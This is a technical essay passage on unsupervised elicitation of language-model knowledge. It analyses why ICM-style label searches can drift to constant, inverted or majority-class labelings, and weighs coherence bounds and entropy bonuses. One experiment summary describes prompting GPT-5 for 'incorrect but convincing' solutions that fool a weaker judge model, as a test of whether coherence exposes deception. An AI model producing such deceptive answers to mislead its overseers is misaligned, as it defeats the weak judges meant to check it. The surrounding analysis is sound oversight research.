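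In 1989 Greig, Porteous and Seheult showed how to compute the most probable two-color picture exactly by finding the maximum flow through a network. This let them check the results of simulated annealing, the technique that ICM borrows. They found that annealing can approximate the true optimum poorly when the cooling schedule is fast enough to be practical. Their method does not extend in any obvious way to pictures with more colors. It doesn't extend to ICM either, because it relies on interactions between pairs of pixels, whereas a language model's prediction depends on all the labels in the prompt together.

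ICM's good benchmark results therefore have two possible explanations. The correct labels may have the highest score, or the search may have stopped before it reached a less accurate labeling that scores higher. Scoring the golden labels and a constant labeling would help distinguish these explanations and would require no search.

### When the model changes too

Repeated fine-tuning adjusts the model and the labels together. Bryant and Williamson (1978), in *Asymptotic-Behavior of Classification Maximum Likelihood Estimates*, studied an early version of this problem, in which each observation is assigned wholly to one class, and the assignments and class parameters are chosen together to maximize the likelihood. They showed that the estimates remain biased however much data there is.

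Suppose that two equally common classes of measurement follow bell curves centered on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best all-or-nothing split is at zero. The group above zero then excludes members of the +1 class that fall below zero and includes members of the −1 class that fall above it. Its average is 1.17 instead of 1, and its standard deviation is 0.80 instead of 1. With more data, the estimates converge to these wrong values. The classes look tighter and farther apart than they are because the same procedure assigns observations to classes and estimates the classes from those assignments.

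The bias can be much worse in a language model, which is far more flexible than a pair of bell curves. If every label is "True", fine-tuning can teach the model to answer "True" with near certainty on any example, including unseen ones. The training loss then approaches zero, so no other labeling can do better. Labeling statements "True" only if they are longer than ten words would do nearly as well if the model could learn the rule. The correct labels will usually do worse, because some of them will be hard for the model to predict.

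Repeated fine-tuning can be constrained more tightly. Qiu and colleagues describe a version that starts again from the original model in each round, trains it on a random part of the current labels, and uses it to relabel the rest. They warn that continuing from the previous round's weights usually ends in model collapse. Because the original model is a fixed reference, a labeling scores well only if that model readily generalizes from one part of the labeling to another, which makes the problem much more like ICM's. Some theorems guarantee that self-training improves accuracy, but they add an assumption about how closely examples of the same class are connected.

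### How an improbable concept becomes cheap

Even with a fixed model, pseudo-likelihood and joint likelihood can favor different labelings. Suppose two labels are either both "True" or both "False", with equal probability. The joint probability that both are "True" is 0.5, because the first label is "True" half the time and the second always matches it. The pseudo-likelihood of the same labeling is 1, because each label is certain given the other.

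A slightly larger example shows how this can change which labeling scores highest. Suppose a model has two concepts that might explain a set of labels, with a prior probability of 0.999 for "truth" and 0.001 for "always True". Under "truth", each label matches the facts with probability 0.9. Under "always True", each label is "True" with probability 0.99, whatever the facts are. Half the statements in the dataset are true.

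The joint probability of a labeling is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two concepts. For 12 examples, the correct labeling has probability 0.999 × 0.9¹², plus a negligible amount from the other concept, which gives a log probability of −1.27. "All True" has probability 0.999 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁶ + 0.001 × 0.99¹², which gives −7.03. The correct labels therefore have a much higher joint score. To get the leave-one-out score, we divide the probability of all 12 labels by the probability of the other 11, once for each label, and add up the logs. This gives −1.26 for the correct labels and −0.15 for "All True", so the constant labeling scores higher on mutual predictability.

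| Examples | Leave-one-out, correct labels | Leave-one-out, "All True" | Joint, correct labels | Joint, "All True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.42 | −4.60 | −0.42 | −4.70 |
| 8 | −0.84 | −1.96 | −0.84 | −6.92 |
| 10 | −1.05 | −0.38 | −1.05 | −7.00 |
| 12 | −1.26 | −0.15 | −1.27 | −7.03 |
| 40 | −4.21 | −0.40 | −4.22 | −7.31 |
| 100 | −10.54 | −1.01 | −10.54 | −7.91 |

The difference comes from the odds on "always True", which start at 999 to 1 against. Each "True" label on a false statement multiplies the odds in its favor by 9.9 (0.99 divided by 0.1), and each "True" on a true statement multiplies them by 1.1. After any 11 of the 12 labels, the odds are at least 169 to 1 in favor. The leave-one-out score uses only predictions made at this stage, when the other labels have already made the improbable concept likely. The joint score predicts the first label without any others, so it includes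 the low probabilities of the first few labels. These add about log 0.001 = −6.9 to the score in total.

However, the joint score counts the low initial probability of "always True" only once, whatever the size of the dataset, while the advantage from more predictable labels (0.99 each under "always True", against 0.9 under the truth concept) accumulates with every example. At about 73 examples, the constant labeling overtakes the correct labels. For the correct labels to still score higher at 256 examples, the size of some ICM runs, the initial probability of "always True" would have to be below about 1 in 40 billion. In the long run, both scores are higher for whichever concept makes its own labels easier to predict. A rule that ignores the facts has an advantage here because the model sometimes gets them wrong.

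Qiu and colleagues argue that the gap between the two scores is small once the context is saturated, meaning that further labels hardly change the model's predictions. They argue that the labeling with the best score on one measure will then be close to the best on the other, and they compare this to the usual practice of using pseudo-likelihood in place of joint likelihood. In the two-concept example, the predictions have nearly saturated by the tenth label, but the two scores rank the labelings differently until there are about 73 examples. The gap arises before saturation and stays at about 6.9 however many labels follow. Pseudo-likelihood has worked as a substitute mainly in fitting parameters to observed data, which doesn't show that it ranks labelings correctly.

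Philosophers have had a similar dispute about reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Qiu and colleagues note that some philosophers worry it is circular to let beliefs support one another in both directions. The leave-one-out score has this problem because each label is used as evidence for all the others and is also scored by how well they predict it.

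### Coherence as description length

Qiu and colleagues build their theory on the joint score, which they call coherence. An efficient code needs about −log₂ P bits to record something that has probability P, so the most coherent labeling also has the shortest description. This length depends on the probabilities the model assigns, so a row of identical labels can have a long description even though it looks simple. In the two-concept example with 12 statements, the correct labels take 1.8 bits and "All True" takes 10.1. With 100 statements, "All True" has the shorter description, at 11.4 bits compared with 15.2 for the correct labels.

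Learning theory gives a reason to prefer short descriptions when some correct labels are available. Only a limited number of labelings can have short descriptions, so one that also matches the known labels is unlikely to match them by luck. Qiu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If a labeling takes L bits and someone checks it against N randomly chosen correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ its overall accuracy differs from its accuracy on those labels by at most

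√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

For a labeling of 100 bits and a 5 percent chance of error, the margin is 32 percentage points with 1,000 known labels and 10 points with 10,000. The bound gives no guarantee when there are no known labels.

Their main algorithm is random resampling, known in statistics as Gibbs sampling. It raises the label probabilities to a power β, and a higher β concentrates it on the most coherent labelings. The theorem about its long-run distribution is standard, and they do not claim it as new. The theorem does not limit how long the algorithm takes to reach that distribution, and raising β can make it much slower to move between distant peaks.

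The same framework connects several methods. Debate, where two copies of a language model argue opposite sides and respond to each other, corresponds to resampling with only two questions. Simple bootstrapping, where each answer is added to the prompt for the next, samples from the same distribution when β is 1 but diverges from it as β moves away from 1. ICM is closely related but is not an instance of the framework, because its score conditions each label on all the others.

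### What the optimality theorem assumes

Their central result, Theorem 5.5, concerns the choice of prior, meaning the probabilities that define description length. The procedure in the theorem picks the labeling with the best accuracy on N known labels minus a penalty for its length. Write K for log₂(1/δ), P for the prior and Q for any distribution over labelings. With probability 1 − δ, and leaving out smaller terms, the accuracy of the chosen labeling is at least

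A(Q) − √(2K/N) − √(2/(NK)) × (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

A(Q) is the average accuracy of labelings drawn from Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how spread out it is. Only the KL(Q‖P) term involves the prior, P. It is the number of extra bits needed to describe draws from Q with a code designed for P. (The printed theorem has the opposite sign on H(Q), but the proof gives the sign used here, and H(Q) doesn't depend on the prior.) If Q is the distribution that generated the true answers, the best prior is the one closest to Q. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the closest available.

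The theorem applies only when K is much larger than the description length. Suppose a labeling takes 100 bits and "much larger" means ten times as large, so that K is 1,000. The second term is then √(2,000/N), which is at least 1 when there are 2,000 or fewer known labels, so the theorem's lower bound on accuracy is zero or negative. Qiu and colleagues point out that anyone can subtract something from a valid lower bound and call a method optimal for the new bound, and that a method can be optimal in the worst case and still do worse than other methods on typical problems. They have not compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment.

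The distribution that generated the true answers also differs from the one that generated the training text. A base model learns to predict what people write, including their misconceptions. The theorem favors priors close to the truth, but it can't establish that a given model is such a prior. Relatedly, Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* proves that when the assumed models are wrong, methods based on description length can keep making more errors than necessary, however much labeled data they receive.

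Qiu and colleagues give a condition that a prior should meet, which is that the true answers have a shorter description than an average set of answers drawn from the prior. If they don't, the search may return coherent but false answers. The two-concept example with 100 statements meets the condition, since the correct labels take 15 bits and a random draw from the prior takes about 47. But "All True" takes only 11 bits, so the search selects it instead. The condition doesn't rule this out because it compares the true answers only with a typical alternative, and the search selects the best one.

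ICM uses no known labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues try to bridge this gap with an identity. If A is the set of new answers and B is the pretraining data, then

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A)

P(B) is fixed, so the new answers that are most probable given the pretraining data also score best on the right-hand side. They must be coherent with each other and make the pretraining data easy to predict. This is similar to rewarding accuracy on known examples and penalizing length, but one objective uses the description length and the other uses its square root.

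Conjecture 5.9 says that the two objectives become equivalent if the number of new examples is right. In simplified notation, the right number is about

¼ × (b²/a) × n/e²

where n is the number of pretraining examples, e is the error rate on them, and b and a are the average bits per pretraining example and per new answer. If b and a are both 1 and the error rate is one half, this is simply n. The argument for the conjecture is heuristic. It assumes that training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that averages settle down in large samples, and Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption in general.

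Too many unlabeled examples can overwhelm what the model learned in pretraining. According to Qiu and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the new examples come from a niche that the pretraining data barely covered, where the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Similarly, in the two-concept example, the initial preference for the truth adds a fixed 6.9 to the joint score, while the pull toward the constant labeling grows with the dataset. This is a problem for unsupervised elicitation because pretraining likely provided little direct evidence on questions that people can't answer.

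### Whether prompts obey the chain rule

All of this assumes that the joint probability doesn't depend on the order of the examples. For two labels, this means that

P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) = P(y₂) × P(y₁ | y₂)

This version of the chain rule holds for any single joint distribution, but a few-shot prompt lists the examples in some order, and a language model's predictions may depend on that order. For any one order, multiplying the model's predicted probabilities gives a joint probability, but another order can give a different one. ICM always puts the example whose label is being predicted last, so each term in mutual predictability comes from a different ordering of the prompt, and there may be no single joint distribution consistent with all of them.

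The order of the training data matters in fine-tuning too. Qiu and colleagues consider the rule a reasonable first approximation for both prompts and fine-tuning, because both resemble Bayesian inference, where the rule holds exactly. They also expect the approximation to be better when the examples are well mixed. Nobody has yet derived a bound on its error.

They correctly add that the algorithms remain well defined without the rule, but the theorems about where those algorithms end up no longer apply. Suppose that label 1 tends to copy label 2, while label 2 tends to be the opposite of label 1. No joint distribution has this property, since a tendency to match is mutual. Plain relabeling would go from True, True to True, False, then False, False, then False, True, and back to the start, so it would have no fixed point. Real prompts are unlikely to produce inconsistencies this severe, and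 anyone with access to the model's probabilities could measure the problem by scoring the same labels in several orders.

### Evidence from experiments

Qiu and colleagues tested whether coherence can reveal false answers that fool a weak judge. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, and for solutions that were "incorrect but convincing". A much weaker model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution separately. But judging the solutions in a group together raised the probability of the honest ones more. Their explanation is that a deceptive solution has to avoid certain true statements, so it fits badly with solutions to related problems. GPT-5 was told to deceive, so the result may not carry over to a model that has learned to deceive through training.

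When the answers are short labels, the measure can also favor identical labels over correct ones. In the two-concept example with 12 statements, the joint log probability of the "All True" labels is 7.4 higher than the sum of their separate log probabilities. For the correct labels, the difference is almost zero, because the model expects each one even without seeing the others. Detailed mathematical arguments can conflict with one another in many ways, but identical labels conflict only if a logical consistency constraint rules them out.

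In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues compared priors by checking whether chatbots with higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers, also gave more coherent answers to research questions. Across the eight chatbots tested, the agreement between ratings and coherence improved as the model used as the prior got larger. It improved most for base models, less for models trained to reason and least for models trained on human preferences. This supports ICM's use of base models only weakly, because the ratings reflect what people like rather than what is true.

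The experiment with school math problems shows that coherence is useful but that pursuing it too far is risky. In a repeat of the experiment, accuracy on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompt rose from about 30 percent to between 38 and 40 percent. The same model scores 44.4 percent in its developer's tests, which use different prompts, so the procedure may mostly be recovering an ability that the starting prompt failed to bring out, which is the purpose of elicitation.

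In preliminary runs, however, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern, and results varied much more from run to run. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the procedure was moving toward answers with high coherence but low accuracy. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers using the original prompt instead of the current one. They report that after many rounds the text sometimes became unnatural to human readers but still scored well on automated benchmarks.

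They suggest stopping earlier, using fewer unlabeled examples, or lowering β. Tuning any of these means comparing results, which again requires some way to measure accuracy.

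## Constant and inverted labels, and the constraints meant to exclude them

Language models tend to repeat an answer that they have seen many times in the prompt. A constant labeling therefore scores well in any search that rewards predictable labels, so the designers of such searches add a rule or a bonus to exclude it. These additions work fairly well against constant labels, but most of them don't stop a search from swapping "True" and "False" throughout.

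### Why a repeated answer predicts itself

In the simplest case, someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n flips should give heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, which is 0.9 after eight heads in a row. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models roughly follow a rule of this kind when the prompt lists past flips, except that they start out biased toward heads and give recent flips more weight.

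If all 256 examples are labeled "True", a predictor that applies the rule to the labels alone, ignoring the statements, gives each label a probability of 256/257 given the others. The mutual predictability of the whole dataset is then about −1. The correct labels would need a typical probability of 0.996 each to match that. A language model's predictions also depend on the statements, and what it learned in training lowers the probability of "True" for the false ones.

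Giving recent labels more weight makes the problem worse, because the learner's initial weight on the other answer shrinks along with the weight of old labels. After 40 identical labels, the plain rule gives that label a probability of 0.976. If each new label also shrinks the weight of everything before it by 10 percent, the probability is 0.9985.

The effect occurs in real classification tasks, even when the model represents the correct answer internally. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models eight examples, all labeled "cat", and then tested them on descriptions of dogs. None got more than 12 percent right, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the examples had balanced labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 86 percent to zero. In a small Llama model with 16 layers, Liu could still read the correct answer almost perfectly from layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14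 the repeated label had replaced it.

One exception among the labels can greatly affect accuracy. When seven of the eight examples were labeled "cat", Qwen3-8B still labeled 42 percent of the dogs correctly. A single corrective example just before the question raised accuracy from zero to 100 percent, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. The coupling model, in which the influence of the other labels grows steadily with their average, does not capture this sudden change when the labels become unanimous.

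On a Bayesian interpretation, eight identical labels are strong evidence that the task is to give the same answer every time, like the "always True" concept in the two-concept example. Liu argues instead that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers. When the examples had varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog". He considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account, since varied nonsense should be uninformative. But a Bayesian learner could also infer that labels come from a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't decide between the two accounts. On either account, a model is unlikely to produce "False" if that label never appears in the prompt.

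It is unclear whether larger models are more prone to this. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the most common label among four examples. But in *BayesBench* (2026), small models often stayed too close to even odds on coin flips, while larger ones frequently became too confident. Liu's largest model had 8 billion parameters, and ICM's experiments on Alpaca and TruthfulQA used a 70-billion-parameter model.

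### Removing the constraint from ICM

Wen and colleagues tested the importance of the logical consistency constraint by removing it and searching for mutual predictability alone. On Alpaca, the search then almost always gave every example the same label. On TruthfulQA this happened rarely, and the results were only moderately worse. They report that removing the constraint often leaves the best achievable accuracy unchanged but makes results more variable, because more runs collapse. They conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the score. This is reasonable for TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca mutual predictability nearly always fails without the constraint.

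The difference is most likely because the model has weaker evidence about Alpaca. Without examples, the base models are right about 50 percent of the time on Alpaca and 60 percent on TruthfulQA. After fine-tuning on ICM's labels, they reach 68.0 and 90.9 percent. To see how much a gap like this could matter in the coupling model, suppose that, from its own evidence alone, the language model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one task and 0.68 on another.

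| Probability of the correct label | Coupling at which "All True" becomes a fixed point | Coupling at which "All True" has the top score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.83 |
| 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.47 |

At a coupling of 1, the constant labeling has the top score on the harder task but isn't stable on the easier one. The same language model could therefore collapse on one dataset and not on the other. The comparison is rough because accuracy is not the same as strength of evidence. Alpaca's golden labels are the majority vote of four people, so some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among them.

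TruthfulQA's claims also contradict one another in ways the model can detect. If several claims each name a different city as the largest of some kind, a prompt that labels them all "True" is obviously wrong, which should make "All True" harder to predict. Contradictions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the search also collapsed on Alpaca, which contains an equally plain or plainer contradiction: both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" for each pair of responses.

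On judging tasks, models may also be more prone to one constant label than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. When three of the four examples in the prompt said "Yes", the model accepted 86.0 percent of answers on one dataset and 83.0 percent on another, where human judges accepted 56.5 and 63.5 percent. When three of the four said "No", its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. The "Yes" result comes from a single set of examples with an unusual mix of question types, although a test with one example at a time pointed the same way. If the pattern holds for Alpaca, its collapses should mostly be to "True", but Wen and colleagues do not report which label they were to.

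### How the constraint does its work

The penalty for contradictions is too small to explain why ICM succeeds on Alpaca. If 256 claims form 128 mirrored pairs, labeling everything "True" incurs a penalty of 256 points, because the published formula counts each contradiction twice. But with α at its usual starting value of 50, that penalty equals only 256/50 = 5.12 in log probability, or 0.02 per label. With α at 20, it equals 0.05 per label. A constant labeling would still score higher than the correct one if its log probability per label were greater by more than that.

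This fits Wen and colleagues' observation that maximizing the score still left substantial contradictions. They therefore added the step that repairs contradictions during the search. They also made the search much more likely to pick an unlabeled example that is logically connected to one it has already labeled, for instance by multiplying its chance of selection by 100. On Alpaca, once "A is better than B" has a label, the search will probably soon give "B is better than A" the opposite label. The prompt then contains a mixture of labels from the beginning, and Liu's results suggest that even a few exceptions can weaken a model's tendency to copy a repeated answer. So the protection probably comes from how the search proceeds, and a different search using the same score might lack it.

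### What each constraint permits

The constraints differ from task to task, and so do the degenerate labelings they let through.

| Task | All "True" | All "False" | Every label inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed if each question has only one wrong answer |
| Alpaca and author gender | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| TruthfulQA, as implemented | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

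On GSM8K, two solutions with different answers cannot both be "True". For a question with four solutions whose answers all differ, this rule allows 5 of the 16 possible labelings, four with a single "True" and one with every solution "False". When Shrivastava and colleagues enforce the rule, they label all of a question's solutions "False" if the model doesn't favor "True" for any of them. If one solution in four is correct, labeling them all "False" is 75 percent accurate even though it rejects every correct solution.

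The GSM8K rule limits inversion. With one right and one wrong answer, the search can swap their labels. With one right answer and three different wrong ones, a full inversion would label all three wrong answers "True", which the rule forbids. The worst labeling it allows accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other three solutions, so two of the four labels are correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues also require solutions with the same final answer to have the same label. This can exclude the correct labeling, because the golden labels depend on the intermediate steps as well. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning has the golden label "False", while a sound solution with the same number has the golden label "True".

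Alpaca and the author-gender task have a stronger rule. If "A is better than B" is "True", then "B is better than A" must be "False", and vice versa. Exactly half the labels are then "True", so they can't be all "True" or all "False". (A rule that only forbade labeling both statements "True" would still allow "All False".) But swapping "True" and "False" everywhere still leaves every pair with opposite labels, so the rule allows both a correct ranking and its exact reverse. The same problem affects any rule that treats the two labels alike.

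Within each pair, the two labels are either both right or both wrong. So if the constraint was working, Shrivastava and colleagues' collapsed Alpaca run probably didn't end in a constant labeling. Its final accuracy of about 46 percent would mean that the search ranked slightly more than half the pairs backwards. Balanced labels can still be unrelated to quality.

### The TruthfulQA leak

In principle, TruthfulQA has the same rule as GSM8K, but the implementation Shrivastava and colleagues describe is different. It requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if their golden labels match, and opposite labels if they differ. For a question with both right and wrong answers, this leaves only the correct labeling and its exact opposite, however many answers there are.

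Their example is a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. Four of the answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and the golden label for each is "False". A model might know that Moscow is a capital but find Saint Petersburg plausible. Under the GSM8K rule, it could label Saint Petersburg "True" and the others "False". Under the implemented rule, all four must share a label, so if the model labels Moscow "False", it must also give Saint Petersburg, the harder case, the correct label.

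The prompt also provides this information. If all four answers are "True", the prompt names four different cities as the biggest, a contradiction that probably makes those labels harder for the model to predict. That favors "All False", the correct labeling for this question, even if the model has no information about any of the cities.

Such grouping can make a model's labels more accurate. Suppose a model judges single answers correctly 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent. If it knows that five answers share a label, a majority vote over its five judgments is right 84 percent of the time. Rules based on the wording of the claims, like those for Alpaca, can also help a model pool its evidence, but unlike this grouping, they don't require anyone to know the answers.

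The leak does not explain all of ICM's success on TruthfulQA. ICM's reported accuracy there is for new examples, where the constraint is not used. Shrivastava and colleagues also applied the leaky rule to the model's zero-shot predictions and fine-tuned on the result, but this did not match the performance of golden labels. The leak does make the ablation harder to interpret, because removing the constraint from TruthfulQA also removes the hints about which answers belong together. Some of the moderate drop in accuracy may come from losing those hints rather than from constant labelings.

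### What ties "True" to truth

Most of the constraints allow inversion, so something else must prevent it, probably the meaning of the words. In a model's training text, "true" is mostly attached to claims that people believed, which should make the model more likely to produce the correct labeling than its opposite.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured the strength of such ties by reversing the labels of the examples in a prompt. With eight correctly labeled movie reviews, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters classified the sentiment of new reviews with 92.5 percent accuracy. With eight reversed labels, its accuracy fell to 47.4 percent, whereas a model that had fully adopted the reversed meaning would have scored close to zero. Across eight tasks, average accuracy was 79.3 percent with correct examples and 52.8 percent with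 reversed ones.

Examples with reversed labels can even improve accuracy. The same model correctly judged whether two questions meant the same thing 40.6 percent of the time without examples, 71.6 percent with reversed examples and 78.4 percent with correct ones. Even wrongly labeled examples can apparently show the model what the task is.

The tie between labels and their usual meaning gets weaker with scale. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models mostly kept to the usual meaning when the examples reversed it, while large models followed the examples, and their accuracy on the original labels fell well below 50 percent. Instruction tuning strengthens the tie, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). Both results are unfavorable for ICM, which relies on base models and is meant to be most useful for very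 capable ones.

The correct labeling scores higher even if the model predicts correct labels only slightly better than inverted ones. Suppose a large model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when the others are correct and 0.90 when they are all inverted. Over 256 examples, the log probabilities sum to about −13 for the correct labeling and −27 for the inverted one. But a search that starts near the inverted labeling may never reach the correct one, because correcting any single label makes the remaining inverted labels harder to predict.

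Wen and colleagues' test with entirely wrong starting labels is relevant to this danger. It used TruthfulQA and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs, and entirely wrong ones caused only a moderate drop.

This is good evidence that a few wrong labels don't make the search fail, but the conditions were favorable. The language model was small, so it probably strongly favored the usual meaning of "True". Its evidence about TruthfulQA is also fairly strong. In the coupling model, if the labels influence one another through the truth of the statements, a search can escape an inverted start only when the coupling is below the first threshold in the earlier table. This threshold is 1.10 for a probability of 0.9 but only 0.38 for 0.68. The TruthfulQA constraint also links answers correctly,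 so one confident judgment can correct all the answers to a question at once. Alpaca would be a harder test, because the evidence is weaker and the constraint doesn't help in this way, but Wen and colleagues describe the test only for TruthfulQA.

ICM's main results suggest that inversion is uncommon in practice. Wen and colleagues scored CCS using whichever end of its direction worked better as "true", but they describe no such adjustment for ICM. If ICM's labels had been fully inverted on TruthfulQA, a model trained on them would have scored near 9 percent instead of 91.

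### Rewarding a mixture of answers

A constraint such as "A beats B" needs examples that contradict one another, which many datasets don't have. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, instead reward a model for using a mixture of answers. Their approach, joint inference, looks for the labels that maximize

log p(y₁, …, y_M | x₁, …, x_M)

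This is the joint likelihood of the labels rather than their mutual predictability.

A whole dataset rarely fits into one prompt, and the correct labels shouldn't depend on the order of the examples. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore average over short random sequences of N examples, usually 16:

S = average of (1/N) Σₙ log p(yₙ | xₙ, the n − 1 labeled examples before it)

With N = 1, this is ordinary zero-shot prediction.

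Short sequences give some protection against constant labels. In the two-concept example, the joint score of one long sequence includes the low initial probability of "always True" only once, but if the data is split into sequences of 16, the score of every sequence includes it. With eight true and eight false statements, the correct labels score −1.69 per sequence and "All True" scores −7.07, however large the dataset is. But if the initial probability of "always True" were 0.2 instead of 0.001, the constant labels would score higher even with these short sequences, at −1.77 compared with −1.91 for the correct labels. Gadetsky and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower with shorter sequences.

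Unsupervised fine-tuning optimizes the score by training a copy of the model, called the task encoder. The copy answers each question separately, and the original model, whose weights stay fixed, scores a sequence of these answers jointly. Reinforcement learning then adjusts a small set of weights added to the copy so that its answers score better. The copy starts out identical to the original, so training begins from zero-shot predictions. Keeping the original fixed is safer than letting one model both write the labels and learn to predict them.

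The copy can still learn to give one answer to everything. Gadetsky and colleagues explain that the original model, having seen the same answer for every example in its context, assigns that answer a high probability. To prevent this, they add a bonus for variety. Let q(y) be the probability that the copy gives answer y, averaged over the whole dataset. The full objective is

S + γH(q), where H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y)

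H(q) is the entropy of the average distribution, and they set its weight, γ, to 10. Because the averaging comes before the entropy, the copy can predict an answer with full confidence on every question and still get the full bonus, as long as it uses all the answers equally often overall. A bonus for the entropy of each separate prediction would reward uncertain predictions.

A weight of 10 makes the bonus very strong. With two possible answers, the bonus is 10 × log 2 = 6.93 for an even split and zero for a constant labeling. S is an average log probability per label and can't exceed zero, so an evenly split labeling beats even a perfectly predictable constant one unless the geometric mean probability of its labels is below about 0.001. Even labels as unpredictable as coin flips would beat the constant labeling, since their S is about −0.69. In effect, the bonus makes the labels roughly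 balanced, and joint likelihood determines which balanced labeling scores highest. Compared with an even split, the bonus is 0.20 lower for a 60–40 split and 0.82 lower for a 70–30 split, which can push labels away from the truth when the real classes are unequal. Like the Alpaca constraint, the bonus is the same for a labeling and its exact inversion.

Their other method, unsupervised in-context learning, does not update the model's weights. It starts with zero-shot answers, then relabels each example by prompting the model with randomly chosen other examples and their labels from the previous round. It usually takes a majority vote over five such prompts and runs for five rounds. It has no entropy bonus, but Gadetsky and colleagues balance the labels in each prompt by hand to prevent biased predictions.

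The table compares both methods with zero-shot prediction and with the same techniques using correct labels. The text tasks use Llama 3.1 8B unless the table names another model, and the image tasks use OpenFlamingo, a model that takes images and text.

| Task | Zero-shot | Unsupervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Unsupervised examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 text tasks | 60.1% | 83.1% | 90.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
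| Subjective or objective sentence | 42.9% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 74.2% | 89.2% |
| Type of question (6 classes) | 42.7% | 61.9% | 93.7% | 59.0% | 72.3% |
| Objects in images (10 classes) | 87.2% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| Counting objects in images | 25.6% | 42.3% | 85.4% | 36.8% | 47.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 42.5% | – | – | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 52.2% | – | – | 91.4% | 89.9% |

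On average, unsupervised fine-tuning closes about three-quarters of the gap between zero-shot prediction and supervised fine-tuning on the text tasks. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the model started slightly below chance but ended at 95.4 percent accuracy, rather than near the 5 percent that inverted labels would have produced. The Qwen result is less convincing evidence of elicitation, since Wen and colleagues warn that Qwen models have serious data leakage problems and can improve on benchmarks even when the rewards are random.

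The methods depend on the scoring model's ability to learn from examples. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, zero-shot prediction and unsupervised in-context learning both scored 50.0 percent. A constant answer would get the same score on balanced data, but accuracy alone can't show that either method produced one. Unsupervised fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to 57.4 percent when it scored its own answers and to 73.4 percent when an 8-billion-parameter model scored them.

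It is unknown how much of this success depends on the entropy bonus. Gadetsky and colleagues describe collapse as a common problem in unsupervised learning, but they don't report a run without the bonus in their main results or appendices. They also balanced the classes in the training and test data for the text tasks, so the even split that the bonus favors was correct for those tasks.

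## Drift to the majority class when true labels are unbalanced

Many of the tasks that motivate unsupervised elicitation involve rare events. If someone wants a language model to find malicious commands among thousands of harmless ones, most of the correct labels are "Safe". A label search can then drift toward labeling everything "Safe", and unlike in a balanced dataset, nearly all of those labels will be right. The few wrong labels will be on the malicious commands, which the model was supposed to find.

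### When the majority outweighs the evidence

In the coupling model, the other labels influence each label with strength J·m, where m is their mean. When the classes are balanced, m is almost zero at the correct labeling. Suppose instead that 90 percent of the examples are true and 10 percent are false, and that the evidence still has strength 1 and favors the correct label for every example. Then m = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 at the correct labeling, so a false example keeps its label only while 0.8J is below 1. Once J exceeds 1.25, the influence of the other labels is stronger than the evidence on each false example, and the correct labeling is no longer a fixed point.

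Each minority label that flips to "True" raises m, which makes the other minority labels more likely to flip. Suppose J is 1.3 and plain relabeling starts from random labels. At first m is near zero, so the labels follow the evidence and approach the correct labeling. When about 88 percent of the labels are "True", m passes 1/1.3 = 0.77, the minority examples start to flip, and the procedure ends at "All True".

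| True : false | J above which the correct labeling is not a fixed point | J above which "All True" outscores it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | None in a large dataset | 1.63 |
| 75 : 25 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| 90 : 10 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 99 : 1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

Some of this pull is reasonable. If 90 percent of statements are true, the odds that a given statement is true start at 9 to 1. Evidence of strength 1 changes those odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A statement with evidence of that strength against it therefore still has a 55 percent chance of being true, if the evidence is only as reliable as its strength implies. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) describes the same effect in software that identifies languages. Even if a text is a hundred times more likely under a model of a rare language than under a model of English, the software will still label it as English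 if English is common enough.

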